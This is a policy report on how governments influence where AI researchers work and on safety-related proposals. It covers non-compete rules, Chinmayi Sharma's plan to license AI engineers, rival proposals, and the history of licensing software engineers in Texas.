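# Policies that change where AI researchers work, and what they do for safety

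## What policies on AI researchers try to change

Governments that want to influence advanced artificial intelligence have mostly restricted chip exports, asked for tests of models, or placed duties on the firms that build them. A smaller group of policies targets researchers, changing who may do AI research, in which country, and for which employer. Supporters of these policies usually want either a stronger national industry or safer AI. The two aims can conflict, because a visa that strengthens one country's companies may also speed up the race to build advanced AI.

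In this report, AI researchers are people who design, train or study advanced AI systems, including the research engineers who write and run the code for experiments. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. There is no official list of frontier labs. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry, has no formal criteria for the companies it tracks, but its analysis of computing power covers five: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs. Compute means the chips and computing time that companies use to train and run AI models.

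A government can act on researchers in four ways.

- It can decide who may practise. Under occupational licensing, only people who hold a licence may do a given kind of work, as with doctors. Registration is lighter: practitioners join a list, accept a code of conduct, and can lose their place for breaking it. A treaty that forbids some kinds of research goes further than either, because it closes the work to everybody.
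- It can decide who may enter the country, through visas such as the H-1B, the main US temporary visa for specialist jobs.
- It can decide who may leave. China requires some leading researchers to get official permission before each trip abroad (travel approval), and a state can also stop a named person from going at all (an exit ban).
- It can employ researchers itself, in public research institutes that run mainly on government money and not for profit, or through fellowships and secondments, which are temporary postings after which a person may return to the old job.

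Licences and exit controls take options away from researchers. Creating public jobs works only if some researchers prefer those jobs to their alternatives, so the alternatives are worth looking at first.

### Where researchers work now

Most people who finish AI doctorates in the United States and Canada take their first jobs in industry. According to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, 62.75% went into industry in 2024, 31.59% into academia and 1.96% (nine people) into government.

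Industry still hires more of these graduates than academia does, but the gap is narrowing. Industry took 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024, while academia's intake rose from 79 to 145. The claim that AI researchers are abandoning universities therefore looks outdated for new graduates, although these figures exclude professors who leave mid-career. University jobs also differ from jobs at frontier labs. Of the 95 notable AI models that Stanford HAI lists for 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and universities produced one.

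Among countries with data, the United States has by far the most leading AI authors and inventors. Stanford HAI put its total at 220,520 in 2025, followed by India (50,460), Germany (48,520), the United Kingdom (34,370) and Canada (31,450). China is missing because the data provider covers only talent outside it. This is a serious gap, since China leads the world in AI publications and citations, and its developers released 30 notable models in 2025, compared with 50 from the United States. The American lead is due more to past arrivals than to present ones. Net movement into the United States, as a twelve-month rolling average, fell from a peak of 324.6 people in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025.

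The frontier labs employ far fewer people than these national totals. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to an article based on the company's registration filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). OpenAI planned to almost double its staff during 2026 (Tetley, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, 2026), from roughly 4,500 to 8,000 (Business Chief, *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors*). Google DeepMind has around 1,000 staff tied to its London office, which is only part of the company (Fortune, 2026).

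Many of these employees are not researchers. When Epoch AI sorted the labs' job advertisements, sales and related roles made up 31% of openings at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI. Openings are a poor guide to existing staff, since one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, but they do show that a lab's total headcount is much larger than its research staff. Most of these policies concern researchers, who probably number in the thousands.

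Pay is harder to measure because labs do not publish what individuals earn, but Anthropic's filing allows a rough estimate. The company spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026. Divided among the 5,300 people it employed in September, that is about $595,000 each for six months, or nearly $1.2 million a year. The real average was probably higher, because the company had fewer staff in the spring. The figure is an average cost across all employees, including recruiters and salespeople, so it is not a researcher's salary. Still, no civil service pays its technical staff anything close to that. Even the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and pays above ordinary civil-service rates, offers a fraction of it.

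The form of pay matters as much as the amount. Anthropic's personnel costs grew over the year by $1.9 billion in stock-based compensation and $510 million in cash. A ministry can raise salaries, with some political difficulty, but it has no shares to offer.

### How people differ from chips

Chips became the favourite target of AI policy partly because regulators can find them. Stanford HAI reports that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of individual labs. Epoch AI used the electric power that OpenAI disclosed for its data centres to estimate that the company had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world total. The uncertainty in such estimates is manageable, although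 nobody outside Google or Meta can tell how much of those companies' compute goes to their frontier labs.

Researchers are harder to count than computing power. Epoch AI warns that even its simple staff counts are not directly comparable, because Google's AI division leaves out support staff whose counterparts OpenAI would include, and companies differ in what they outsource. Researchers also have no standard unit like the H100. Counting everyone who has published or patented in AI gives 220,000 Americans, while counting only people who could lead the training of a frontier model would give a very small number that no one has established. A law has to set its definition somewhere between the two, and that choice largely determines what the law does.

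The second difference is that researchers carry unwritten know-how, such as which approaches failed and what a training run looks like shortly before it goes wrong. Some of it belongs to teams more than to individuals. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) notes that research programmes depend on trust, institutional knowledge and long-standing teams. So when a government hires one person away from a lab, it may gain less than the lab loses.

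Researchers can also quit, and they often do. In June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of its Gemini models, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other (Fortune, 2026). Thinking Machines Lab, a well-funded start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year. Researchers leave partly for money, but those Axios describes also care about access to compute, influence over what gets built, and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. Some also feel hurried because they expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over more of the research. A public employer cannot match the pay or, usually, the compute, but it may be able to offer some influence and freedom.

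Finally, people have rights, so in most legal systems a rule that keeps someone from travelling, publishing or working in a chosen field needs a much stronger justification than holding a shipment of chips at customs for months. Courts can strike down such a rule. Researchers can also organise, as DeepMind staff in London did in 2026 when they sought union recognition out of concern about military uses of their work. Google refused to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

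### How moving researchers could affect safety

That union campaign is an example of the most direct way people can affect safety, which is through what they do inside the labs. Staff who are hard to replace can object to a project, insist on a test, or leave. Few seem to work on safety full time. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the people focused on it might fit on a single transatlantic flight. This is a columnist's rough estimate and depends on what counts as safety work, but if it is roughly right, a policy that moves even fifty of these people matters. Such a policy could easily do harm, for example if a public institute recruits a lab's most careful researchers and leaves the lab with fewer of them.

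The institute gains expertise outside the labs, which regulators badly need. An official who has never trained a large model will struggle to judge a company's account of its own safeguards. Outsiders can't simply ask the people who have, either. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, described growing frustration among DeepMind's London staff at legally binding limits on what they may say in public. Labs can also invite outsiders in. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods, presumably because labs often want to hire the people qualified to assess them.

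These policies can also affect the pace of competition. If a policy draws researchers out of frontier work, progress may slow and leave more time for safety research. If it shifts them from a leading lab to a weaker one, the two may become more closely matched, depending on how much the researchers' ideas help each lab. Epoch AI argues that clever methods let a lab with little compute catch up only if they help it much more than they help rivals with more compute. If both gain equally, a tenfold gap in compute stays tenfold. Researchers who leave may also start a new competitor. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems, left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that Fortune reports is worth $5.1 billion after a first funding round of $1.1 billion.

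The last route is leakage, since researchers who change employer or country take knowledge with them, even if they take no files. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI, and Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used internal Apple codenames to draw confidential information out of prospective hires. Axios covers the dispute as one over business secrets. The worry is greater when the knowledge is a method that makes models more dangerous, or when it reaches a rival state. Leakage can also help safety, because a technique for catching deceptive behaviour in a model does more good when more labs know it.

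People who agree on all of this still disagree about whether researchers should be concentrated in a few labs. Supporters argue that a handful of companies is easier to watch than fifty, that secrets are safer when fewer companies hold them, that a lab with a comfortable lead can slow down, and that safety researchers do their best work where they have access to the most capable models. Opponents answer that concentration leaves the companies to judge themselves, because their most knowledgeable critics work for them and are bound by confidentiality terms, and that several well-matched labs with similar staff will race anyway. The disagreement depends mostly on how much people trust the labs' managers and whether they expect dispersed researchers to join regulators and universities or to found more labs. Those who expect more labs will regard most attempts at dispersal as a mistake.

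### Non-compete clauses

Governments already influence where AI researchers work through employment law, above all the rules on non-compete clauses, which bar an employee from joining or starting a rival for a period after leaving. California, home to most of the large American labs, does not enforce these clauses, though employers there can still sue over stolen secrets. In Britain, where DeepMind has its headquarters, courts will enforce a clause if it protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and area, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway's guide *Restrictive covenants and reform*. The government also suspects that employees obey clauses no court would uphold. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, lowered its estimate of senior hiring at new AI labs partly because of non-competes lasting six to twelve months, though this is an assumption and not a measurement.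 British ministers announced a three-month limit in May 2023 but then took no action, according to DLA Piper's *Working paper seeks views on options to reform non-competes in employment contracts*. A new consultation closed in February 2026. Its options included a complete ban, as in California, and a ban only for people who earn less than a threshold, perhaps £125,140 (Global Workplace Insider, 2025). The CMA (2026), Britain's competition authority, prefers a ban below a threshold and a legal limit on length above it. Senior AI researchers would almost certainly earn more than the threshold, so the limit would apply to them rather than the ban.

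### Three questions for every policy

Three questions matter for every policy on researchers, and non-competes are a convenient place to try them out. The first is whether the policy can be carried out. California has already banned non-competes, and other legislatures could do the same without a list of AI researchers. The second is whether the policy moves people. A ban probably does, but its effect depends on what the same people would have done anyway, and researchers also change jobs in London, where California's ban doesn't apply. Similarly, a fellowship doesn't move anyone if it hires somebody who had already decided to leave a lab.

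The third test is whether the policy makes AI safer. A ban on non-competes makes it easier for researchers to resign from a lab over its conduct and go straight to another, but also to take a dangerous method with them. It is unknown which effect is larger. A policy can pass the first two tests and still leave the third unresolved, or fail it if the researchers it moves end up somewhere that speeds up the AI race.

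## Chinmayi Sharma's proposal to license AI engineers

Rules on non-competes apply to workers in every trade, but Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes a rule specifically for AI. She argues that nobody should build a commercial AI product without a personal licence, and that a board should be able to revoke that licence. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023) sketched the idea in the legal publication Lawfare. *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, a 2025 article in the Washington University Law Review, sets out the full proposal. Its title refers to the doctors' promise to do no harm.

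Sharma's "AI engineers" overlap only partly with the people who work at frontier labs, which matters a good deal for safety. They include a developer at a small health company who adapts somebody else's model to read X-rays, and they exclude many researchers.

### How the licence would work

Legislators would first have to pass a statute that bans unlicensed people from building AI for the market and creates a board to issue licences. American states license most professions, and in 2023 Sharma left open whether the states or the federal government should act. She now prefers a single federal board because AI products easily cross state lines. Practitioners and members of the public would sit on the board.

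The board would begin by defining AI engineering. Training a model would count, and configuring one probably would. Sharma leaves the board to decide whether gathering training data and testing the finished model count too. She wants it to be free to revise the definition later, much as nurse practitioners now do work that was once reserved for doctors. She would not require a licence for scientists in research labs or contributors to open-source projects, who publish code for anyone to use. In her view they aren't building systems for public consumption, just as a medical researcher who studies a treatment in a laboratory isn't practising medicine.

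Applicants would need some standardised training and would have to show they are competent. The Lawfare article leaves open whether there should be an examination, whether applicants need particular degrees or years of experience, and whether a licence should ever expire. Sharma does think AI degrees should require a course in safety, security or ethics, which few now do.

Licensed engineers would then have to follow a code of conduct and detailed practice guidelines. She models the guidelines on the manual that American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders. Thousands of experts spent six years reviewing research for it, testing draft criteria in the field and taking public comments. Colleagues or outsiders could report an engineer who broke the guidelines, for instance by never checking training data for private information. A tribunal would investigate and could impose a fine,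 retraining, a period of supervision or loss of the licence.

Under the last part of the scheme, people harmed by a badly built system could sue the engineer for malpractice. A jury in an ordinary negligence case decides what a reasonable person would have done, but in a malpractice case it decides whether the defendant followed the customs of the profession, based on testimony from other professionals. Under this customary care standard, an engineer who follows a minority school of thought is protected as long as responsible experts support it. Professionals also can't avoid malpractice claims by putting a waiver in a contract. Sharma expects employers to buy malpractice insurance for their engineers, as hospitals do for their doctors.

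### Why she targets engineers and not companies

Sharma traces most harm from AI to decisions engineers make early on, such as which data to use and how to test the result. Her opening example is the rush to build medical AI during the COVID-19 pandemic. Developers produced hundreds of tools within months, some in as little as four weeks, and hospitals used them on patients. One review she cites covered 731 prediction models and found five that performed adequately in studies with a low risk of bias. Many of the faults were elementary, such as poor data and weak methods, and a trained engineer with enough time should catch them.

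She argues that companies have little reason to prevent such faults. Customers can't see them, and a firm that takes time to look for them falls behind firms that don't. Regulators are slow and short of expertise, and people who sue over AI struggle to prove what went wrong inside the system. Engineers have the knowledge that regulators and plaintiffs lack, and many went into AI hoping to do some good. She wants the licence to give them leverage over their employers. A hospital may want to cut its budget, but it can't order doctors to commit malpractice, and a doctor who refuses can point to a rule that the hospital didn't write.

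The profession could also collectively refuse certain work. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to assist in torture, and Sharma imagines AI engineers declining to build facial recognition for the police. They might agree that nobody should openly release highly capable models, in which case Meta could not order its staff to do so.

If governments license companies or models, compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, and talent gathers at the few large ones that can pay. Sharma is suspicious of big AI companies' support for this kind of licence. Engineers keep a personal licence when they change jobs. An engineer who disagrees with her employer can resign, start a rival firm, and show investors a credential that her old employer cannot withdraw.

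The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. Compliance costs do tend to favour large firms, but a missing credential is probably not what keeps engineers from founding rivals. Well-known researchers already leave frontier labs and raise money easily, but their new companies lack compute. Sharma cites an estimate that the cost of training a system could rise from $4 million to as much as $500 million in under ten years. A licence might help a less famous engineer who wants to sell software to hospitals. But compulsory licensing also shrinks the pool of people a start-up can hire, and big companies can more easily afford the wages and insurance that follow. Even if the plan worked, its effect on safety would be unclear, because more rivals may add to the racing that Sharma hopes licensed engineers will slow down.

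It is also hard to say whether the licence would change where many people work. Some self-taught engineers might move into exempt research, or go abroad, to avoid the entry requirements. Most would presumably qualify and stay where they are, with more power to say no.

### A launch before the tests are finished

Suppose Dana, an engineer at a large AI company, is in charge of testing a new model and needs three more weeks. A rival plans to make an announcement on Thursday, so her manager wants to launch on Wednesday and finish the tests afterwards.

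Dana is invented, but the situation is realistic. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described two similar cases at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board that was supposed to coordinate such decisions between Microsoft and OpenAI. OpenAI later launched its GPT-4o voice assistant a day before a Google event, and people inside the company worried that it had not been able to fully carry out its safety commitments. Toner added that staff at several companies had told her they wanted external guardrails they could point to. David Evan Harris, a former research manager at Meta, mentioned Sharma's paper at the same hearing, which is listed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024).

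Without a licence, Dana can argue, resign or go along. If she refuses, her manager can give the job to someone else and, in most American states, dismiss her without a reason.

Now suppose Dana holds a licence, and the profession's guidelines require engineers to complete certain tests and record the results before a model of this kind goes on sale. She can say that approving the launch would break the rule and might end her career. If the company overrules her, it creates a written record that a future plaintiff could use against it. The manager can still look for a more willing colleague, but anyone qualified to approve the launch would be risking their licence too. This is probably the biggest change, because a shared rule makes it harder to get around one engineer's objection by asking another.

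A lot depends on how specific the rule is. If the guidelines require only adequate testing, the company will find an expert who thinks two weeks was adequate.

The protection could also fail because hundreds of people may work on a large model, and each can say that somebody else built the dangerous part. Sharma answers with the example of the Hyatt Regency disaster of 1981, when a walkway in a Kansas City hotel collapsed and killed 114 people. The main engineer had verbally approved an unsafe design change and argued that another engineer was responsible for that part. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed, holding that whoever puts a seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. An AI profession could adopt the same rule, which would settle who is to blame. But the example is slightly awkward for Sharma, because the hotel's designers already had professional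 standards and seals, and the walkway still fell. A company could also choose engineers to sign because they are willing to do so.

The proposal also offers weak protection against dismissal. Sharma relies mostly on the employer's fear of liability, which does little for Dana if the company sidelines her six months later and gives another reason. Much of the pay at frontier labs comes in stock, so losing the job could be very expensive even for someone who finds a new one within a week.

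The company could also avoid the American board by having a team in another country finish the model, unless the statute also required a licensed engineer to approve whatever the company sells in the United States. Or the company could use the model only internally, say to write code and run experiments for the next one. It could then claim the research exemption because there would be no commercial product, and Dana's licence would give her no grounds to refuse, however dangerous the model was.

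### A smaller profession that signs off

A proposal from Ireland deals with some of these problems. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) suggests a new profession with the working title "AI Architect". Most developers would need no licence, but the law would require an Architect to approve certain AI systems at set points between the first data checks and deployment, and again after any substantial change. The Architect would also have to make sure that explanations of a system's decisions are accurate, because companies sometimes have reasons to give misleading ones.

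The Architect's professional duties would override duties to the employer, as they do for solicitors who work in a company's legal department. NiFhaolain and colleagues also want explicit protection against dismissal, so that an Architect fired for refusing to sign could claim wrongful dismissal. Architects would have to carry insurance, as members of 69 of Ireland's 229 regulated professions must. All 69 deal with health, safety or people's rights. AI can affect all three, but the people who build it have no comparable obligation.

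Governments could introduce the system gradually, by first requiring an Architect's signature on the AI they buy. This seems much easier than licensing every AI engineer in a country. The requirement would also depend on where the AI is used, so a company would gain little by moving its developers abroad. But the company would still choose and pay the person who signs, and it is doubtful that one person can vouch for everything that went into a very large model. NiFhaolain and colleagues propose to test the idea by comparing projects that violated human rights with projects that had an Architect, which won't be possible until some government creates the profession.

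### Whether AI work counts as a profession

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, has doubts about the malpractice part of the plan. In a 2020 article, he argued that courts should treat an occupation as a profession if its practitioners have to rely on judgement because the science is inexact, bad outcomes happen even when the work is competent, and society can't do without the service. He concluded that ordinary software developers meet these criteria. In *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024), he found it less clear that people who build AI do.

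Choi's reasons are partly technical. Programmers write conventional software line by line, and a single bad line can cause a failure anywhere, so a program that passes a thousand tests may still fail the next one. A neural network learns a smooth pattern from data. Its builders can hold back some of the data, test the finished model on it, and get a fair idea of how the model will do on similar cases. They also make fewer decisions than programmers do, mainly about the type of network, the training settings and the data. Choi therefore thinks experts may eventually agree on good practice, though he accepts that much of the work is still trial and error. If they do agree, juries could apply the ordinary test of reasonable care, with no special deference to the profession.

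AI passes the second test easily, since a model only approximates the world and will sometimes be wrong. Choi hesitates most over the third. When he wrote, AI mostly improved services that people already had, and few would have suffered badly without it. He also found it odd to let a field govern itself when its leading figures were warning that AI might destroy humanity. So for the time being he preferred strict liability, under which builders pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American law treated early aviation this way until flying became safer and more common.

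Some of Choi's argument has dated, since people rely on AI far more than they did in early 2024, although heavy use doesn't mean they couldn't do without it. His description of the work also fits a small team training a model to spot tumours more closely than it fits a frontier lab, where staff have to decide which behaviour to reward and which dangerous abilities to look for. A good score on held-back data is little evidence that they chose well. Choi notes that systems which generate new material are much harder to check. On the first test, then, frontier work may look more like a profession than his article suggests.

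Sharma says that courts will refuse to apply customary care to AI engineers unless a formal licensing system exists. Choi disagrees, saying that a licence is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that judges developed malpractice law for doctors when medical training was poor and the profession was deeply divided. His historical evidence seems stronger. If he is right, the statute would have to state explicitly which standard courts should use, since they might not apply customary care on the basis of a licence alone.

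The choice of standard matters to victims as well. Jotwell, a site on new legal scholarship, reviewed Choi's article and noted that a professional standard would give legal force to the field's ethical principles, while ordinary reasonable care might expose developers to much greater liability. The customary standard therefore partly protects engineers from juries. Sharma presents this as an advantage for engineers who do careful work. But the standard works only if the customs are good. If every lab launches models with unfinished tests, that is the custom, and Dana's manager could correctly tell her that her signature is defensible.

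Choi and Sharma do agree that courts should look at the people who make and maintain AI systems. In a later piece quoted in Slashdot's *Can AI Developers Be Held Liable for Negligence?*, Choi favoured negligence law because it examines these people, whom most safety proposals ignore.

### Standards, boards and enforcement

Sharma said in an interview published by Fordham that AI already has some standards, though critics often tell her the field is too young for them. She added that a professional standard can accommodate several schools of thought. Medicine has rules even though doctors don't always know why the drugs they prescribe work. Even a crude set of rules could forbid the worst practices in AI, such as testing a model on data unlike any it will process in use.

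This is a good answer for the pandemic tools. It is weaker for frontier models, because there is no agreed way to establish that a very capable model is safe, so a guideline has no such test to require. Speed is a problem too. Petri Aukia, a reader of the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, commented that licensing suits slow-moving fields and that in a fast one examiners would end up testing obsolete skills. Sharma expects engineers to update their rules faster than legislators could, and she is probably right. But the psychiatric manual she admires took six years, and several generations of AI models can be released in that time.

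Asked about innovation in an interview with Fordham, Sharma distinguished discovery from commercialisation and said she was content for fewer products to reach the market as long as research stays free. Drug companies, similarly, may investigate what they like but can't sell all of it. The research exemption makes the proposal easier for scientists to accept, but it is also essential to her case, so she could not simply drop it to cover more dangerous work.

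Sharma takes the danger of captured boards more seriously. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and licence holders often sit on the boards that decide who may compete with them. She argues that the evidence against licensing in general is weaker than critics claim, although economists had already been measuring its effects for years. She would still fill half the board seats with people who don't practise AI engineering, and she relies on the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition and consumer agency, to bring antitrust cases against boards that misbehave. Clive Robinson, one of Schneier's regular commenters, expects the profession to split as in accountancy, where he says junior staff do the work and the partners who sign it take most of the fees.

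Boards can also be too lenient. Sharma quotes a description of medical discipline as "too slow, too secret, too soft, and too self-regulated", and blames much of this on a lack of money and staff. She wants a well-funded board, open proceedings and perhaps a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the standards, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for accounting. These measures would help, but an agency that enforces technical standards needs people who understand them. The government has trouble hiring such people, as Sharma points out in her argument against ordinary regulation.

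Schneier (2024), in *Licensing AI Engineers*, saw the appeal of the idea but doubted that it was feasible, after decades of argument about licensing software engineers. By then, American examiners had introduced a licensing exam for software engineers and dropped it.

Stephen, a reader commenting on the page, objected that doctors and lawyers live among the people they serve, in every state, and a bad one gets a reputation. AI designers cluster in a few places, may never meet a user, and often have reasons to work in secret. He concluded that licensing would have to rely on the good intentions of people with weak incentives to behave well. Concentration would help by giving a licensing board fewer workplaces to watch, and Choi thinks a small community may find it easier to agree on good practice. But the board's expert members would come from the same few companies as the engineers they judge,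 and some would own stock in those companies.

Secrecy is the harder part of Stephen's complaint. Sharma hopes the profession would require its members to share information about serious risks, much as American doctors condemn colleagues who keep a new surgical technique to themselves. This duty would conflict with the confidentiality terms that frontier labs impose on staff, so the statute would have to specify which prevails. Otherwise Dana could be sued for disclosing a risk even though she could lose her licence for withholding it.

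Other readers doubted that a national licence could reach everyone. One pointed out on Schneier's page that anybody can download a model and modify it in private. Another compared AI with human cloning, which he said had moved to South Korea when the United States made it difficult. A licensing board can do little about private modification or work that moves abroad, but both matter less for ordinary commercial products, whose makers need customers and a bank account.

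### Bills since 2025

Legislators have shown more interest in licensing systems than in licensing people. The New York State Assembly's *advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (2025) resembles Sharma's proposal in including an ethical code of conduct, but it would license "high-risk" AI systems and their operators. An operator is whoever distributes a system and controls its development, and can be a corporation. For openly published code, the operator would be the platform that hosts it. Engineers would not need a licence, so the bill is close to the kind of scheme Sharma thinks will entrench large firms. It was still in committee at its latest recorded action, on 7 January 2026, according to Legilist's *A 3356*. Its sponsor, Clyde Vanel, had introduced an earlier version in October 2023, which went to the same committee (New York State Assembly, 2023).

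A bill in Hawaii would ban AI products from the state unless someone first proves to a new state office that they are safe (Civil Beat, *SB 2923*, 2026). It would not regulate engineers. Tennessee and Idaho have enacted what MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* calls AI professional licensing laws, but these protect the therapy profession by stopping chatbots from posing as qualified therapists. In August 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed enacted measures on AI developers from Illinois, New York and Virginia, none of which licenses engineers.

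### Careless products and frontier research

A licence could plausibly reduce the harm from careless products. The many people who now build AI for hospitals, employers and police forces vary in ability, and a well-trained colleague would spot some of their mistakes. The systems go to identifiable customers, victims can sometimes show what happened to them, and insurers can pay for the damage. Medical and engineering licences operate under roughly the same conditions. The case rests on analogy and the benefit might be small, but the mechanism is easy to understand.

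The safety benefit of licensing is much harder to see in frontier research. The people who train the most capable models are among the best qualified in the world, so a test of competence would exclude few of them. Danger is more likely to come from pressure to move quickly, or from properties of the models that nobody yet knows how to test for. A malpractice suit would be little use after a catastrophe that no insurer could cover. The proposal also exempts research labs, which excludes much of the work that worries safety researchers, including models that a company trains but never sells.

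A legislature could narrow the exemption, for example by requiring a licensed engineer to approve any very large training run, whether or not it leads to a product. It would then have to define "very large", which is usually done with a compute threshold. Sharma criticises those thresholds because, as methods improve, less compute can produce equally harmful systems. The legislature could also require approval before a lab uses a model internally, but a board would then have to learn about models that labs prefer to keep secret.

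Collective refusal is the part of Sharma's plan that could do the most for safety. If the profession forbade its members to release a certain kind of model, or to let one run without monitoring, a frontier lab in the United States could not avoid the rule by replacing one engineer with another. But the profession would have to agree on what is too dangerous, and many of its most influential members work for the companies that want to build it.

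## Earlier attempts to license or register software engineers

In 1998, Texas became the first American state to license software engineers, more than two decades before Sharma proposed a licence for people who build AI. The licence changed very little. A national exam followed in 2013, drew a few dozen candidates and ended in 2019. Britain has relied on a voluntary register run by a professional body. Its government is now helping to create a profession for people who check AI systems, but not for people who build them.

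### Texas and the word "engineer"

Texas created its engineering board in 1937, after an explosion at a school in New London killed nearly 300 students and teachers. The law reserved the practice of engineering and the title "engineer" for licence holders. According to the history published by the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors, legislators exempted employees of private industry in 1965, mostly because companies found the requirement too restrictive.

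That exemption largely determined who in software needed a licence. The Texas Legislature's *The Texas Engineering Practice Act* requires one of people who offer engineering services to the public, but not of people who research, develop or design their own company's products, and it expressly counts software as a product. The board therefore gained authority over consultants and hardly anybody else when it recognised software engineering as a discipline. A programmer who wrote the code for a pacemaker needed no licence if she worked for the manufacturer.

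The same gap matters less in civil engineering, where individuals and small firms sell designs directly to governments and the public, and states require a licensed engineer to authorise certain plans. It matters more in software because companies write most of it, including most software whose failure could kill people.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main American society of computer scientists, came out against the licence in May 1999. Its council explained why in *Not Now, Not Like This*. The Texas board had told an ACM panel that it wanted to ensure public safety, so the panel asked whether any test could show that a person would write safe programs. It concluded that nobody knew how to devise one. Programmers had no equivalent of building codes. The council feared that if ACM helped write an exam, the public would believe the problem had been solved.

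The council also suspected that engineering bodies wanted the licensing fees. Traditional engineering was attracting relatively fewer people than software, and Canadian engineering associations had sued a university in Newfoundland for teaching "software engineering" outside its engineering college. Some panel members disagreed with the council, thinking that licensing was coming anyway and ACM should help do it well, or that the effort of writing an exam would make the field mature.

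ACM then asked a second group to look specifically at safety-critical software. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who chaired it, reported in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?* that the group unanimously thought the existing engineering licence would be neither practical nor effective. Some of their reasons applied only to that licence. Candidates first had to pass an eight-hour general exam that included chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, and engineers might need a separate licence in every state where they worked.

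Other reasons apply to almost any licence for software or AI. Examiners took about three years to update a test, so it would usually be out of date. They had dropped every question that needed a human marker after candidates brought legal challenges, and Knight and Leveson doubted that multiple choice could measure the skill that safety-critical work requires. It was unclear who would need the licence, since designers, coders, testers and managers all affect whether a program is safe. An exam for minimal competence would have to pass most candidates, because employers were short of programmers.

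The computer scientist David Parnas took the opposite view. In *Licensing Software Engineers in Canada* (2002), he pointed out that software had replaced mechanical and electrical parts in medical devices, factories and aircraft, so the usual grounds for regulating engineers now covered programmers too.

ACM's argument about testing is a little too strong. No medical exam guarantees that a doctor will never harm a patient, and a licence can be worth having even if it only keeps out the worst practitioners. But this defence works only where bad practitioners cause much of the harm, which is truer of hospital software than of frontier labs. The labs are now about as able to test for safety as ACM thought programmers were in 1999.

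### An exam with 81 candidates

Texas at first let experienced software engineers qualify without an exam. It closed that route in 2006, and candidates then had to take an exam in another branch of engineering. A consortium of the Texas board, two bodies from the electrical engineers' institute IEEE, and the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) therefore developed a software exam. The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which runs all the states' licensing exams, first offered it in 2013.

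NCEES announced that the first five annual sittings of its software engineering exam drew 81 candidates in total, and that only 19 people registered for the sixth. NCEES reviews any exam that attracts fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two consecutive sittings. In February 2018 its board decided to discontinue the exam after one last sitting in April 2019.

In April 2017, the software exam had 15 first-time takers, fewer than other small disciplines such as naval architecture (55) and chemical engineering (317), according to NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018). NSPE's *NCEES Takes Industry Exemptions, Approves Computer-Based PE* reported that more than 25,000 people a year were taking PE exams across all disciplines shortly before the software exam began.

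The simplest explanation is that very few software engineers needed the licence. Several states had said they would require it for certain software work, but nearly all states exempted people employed by companies. Tim Miller, who directed the exams at NCEES, told NSPE that it is hard to get people to sit an exam if state boards aren't regulating the profession. He also noticed that few software graduates were taking the general exam that comes first. Collins, a member of IEEE-USA's licensing committee, thought this exam was an obstacle because many competent software engineers had never studied what it covers. Those who can pass it may still qualify through the computer engineering exam, which includes some software.

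Employers didn't ask for the licence either. Four years after Texas introduced it, two professors at Rice University in Houston wrote in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that no student had asked them about it and that it was basically invisible in the state's software companies. They had opposed the licence from the start and welcomed this outcome. The only effect they reported at Rice was that their "software engineering" course had been renamed "software construction".

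Texas never tried a compulsory licence, so its experience doesn't show that one for AI engineers would fail in the same way. For most software engineers the Texas licence was optional, took a lot of time and was of no use at work, so they sensibly ignored it. AI engineers could not ignore the licence in Sharma's plan, which would ban unlicensed people from building commercial AI. The Texas history does suggest that such a ban would be hard to pass. Industry won its exemption in 1965 and still has it, although NCEES set up a task force around 2012 to campaign against such exemptions.

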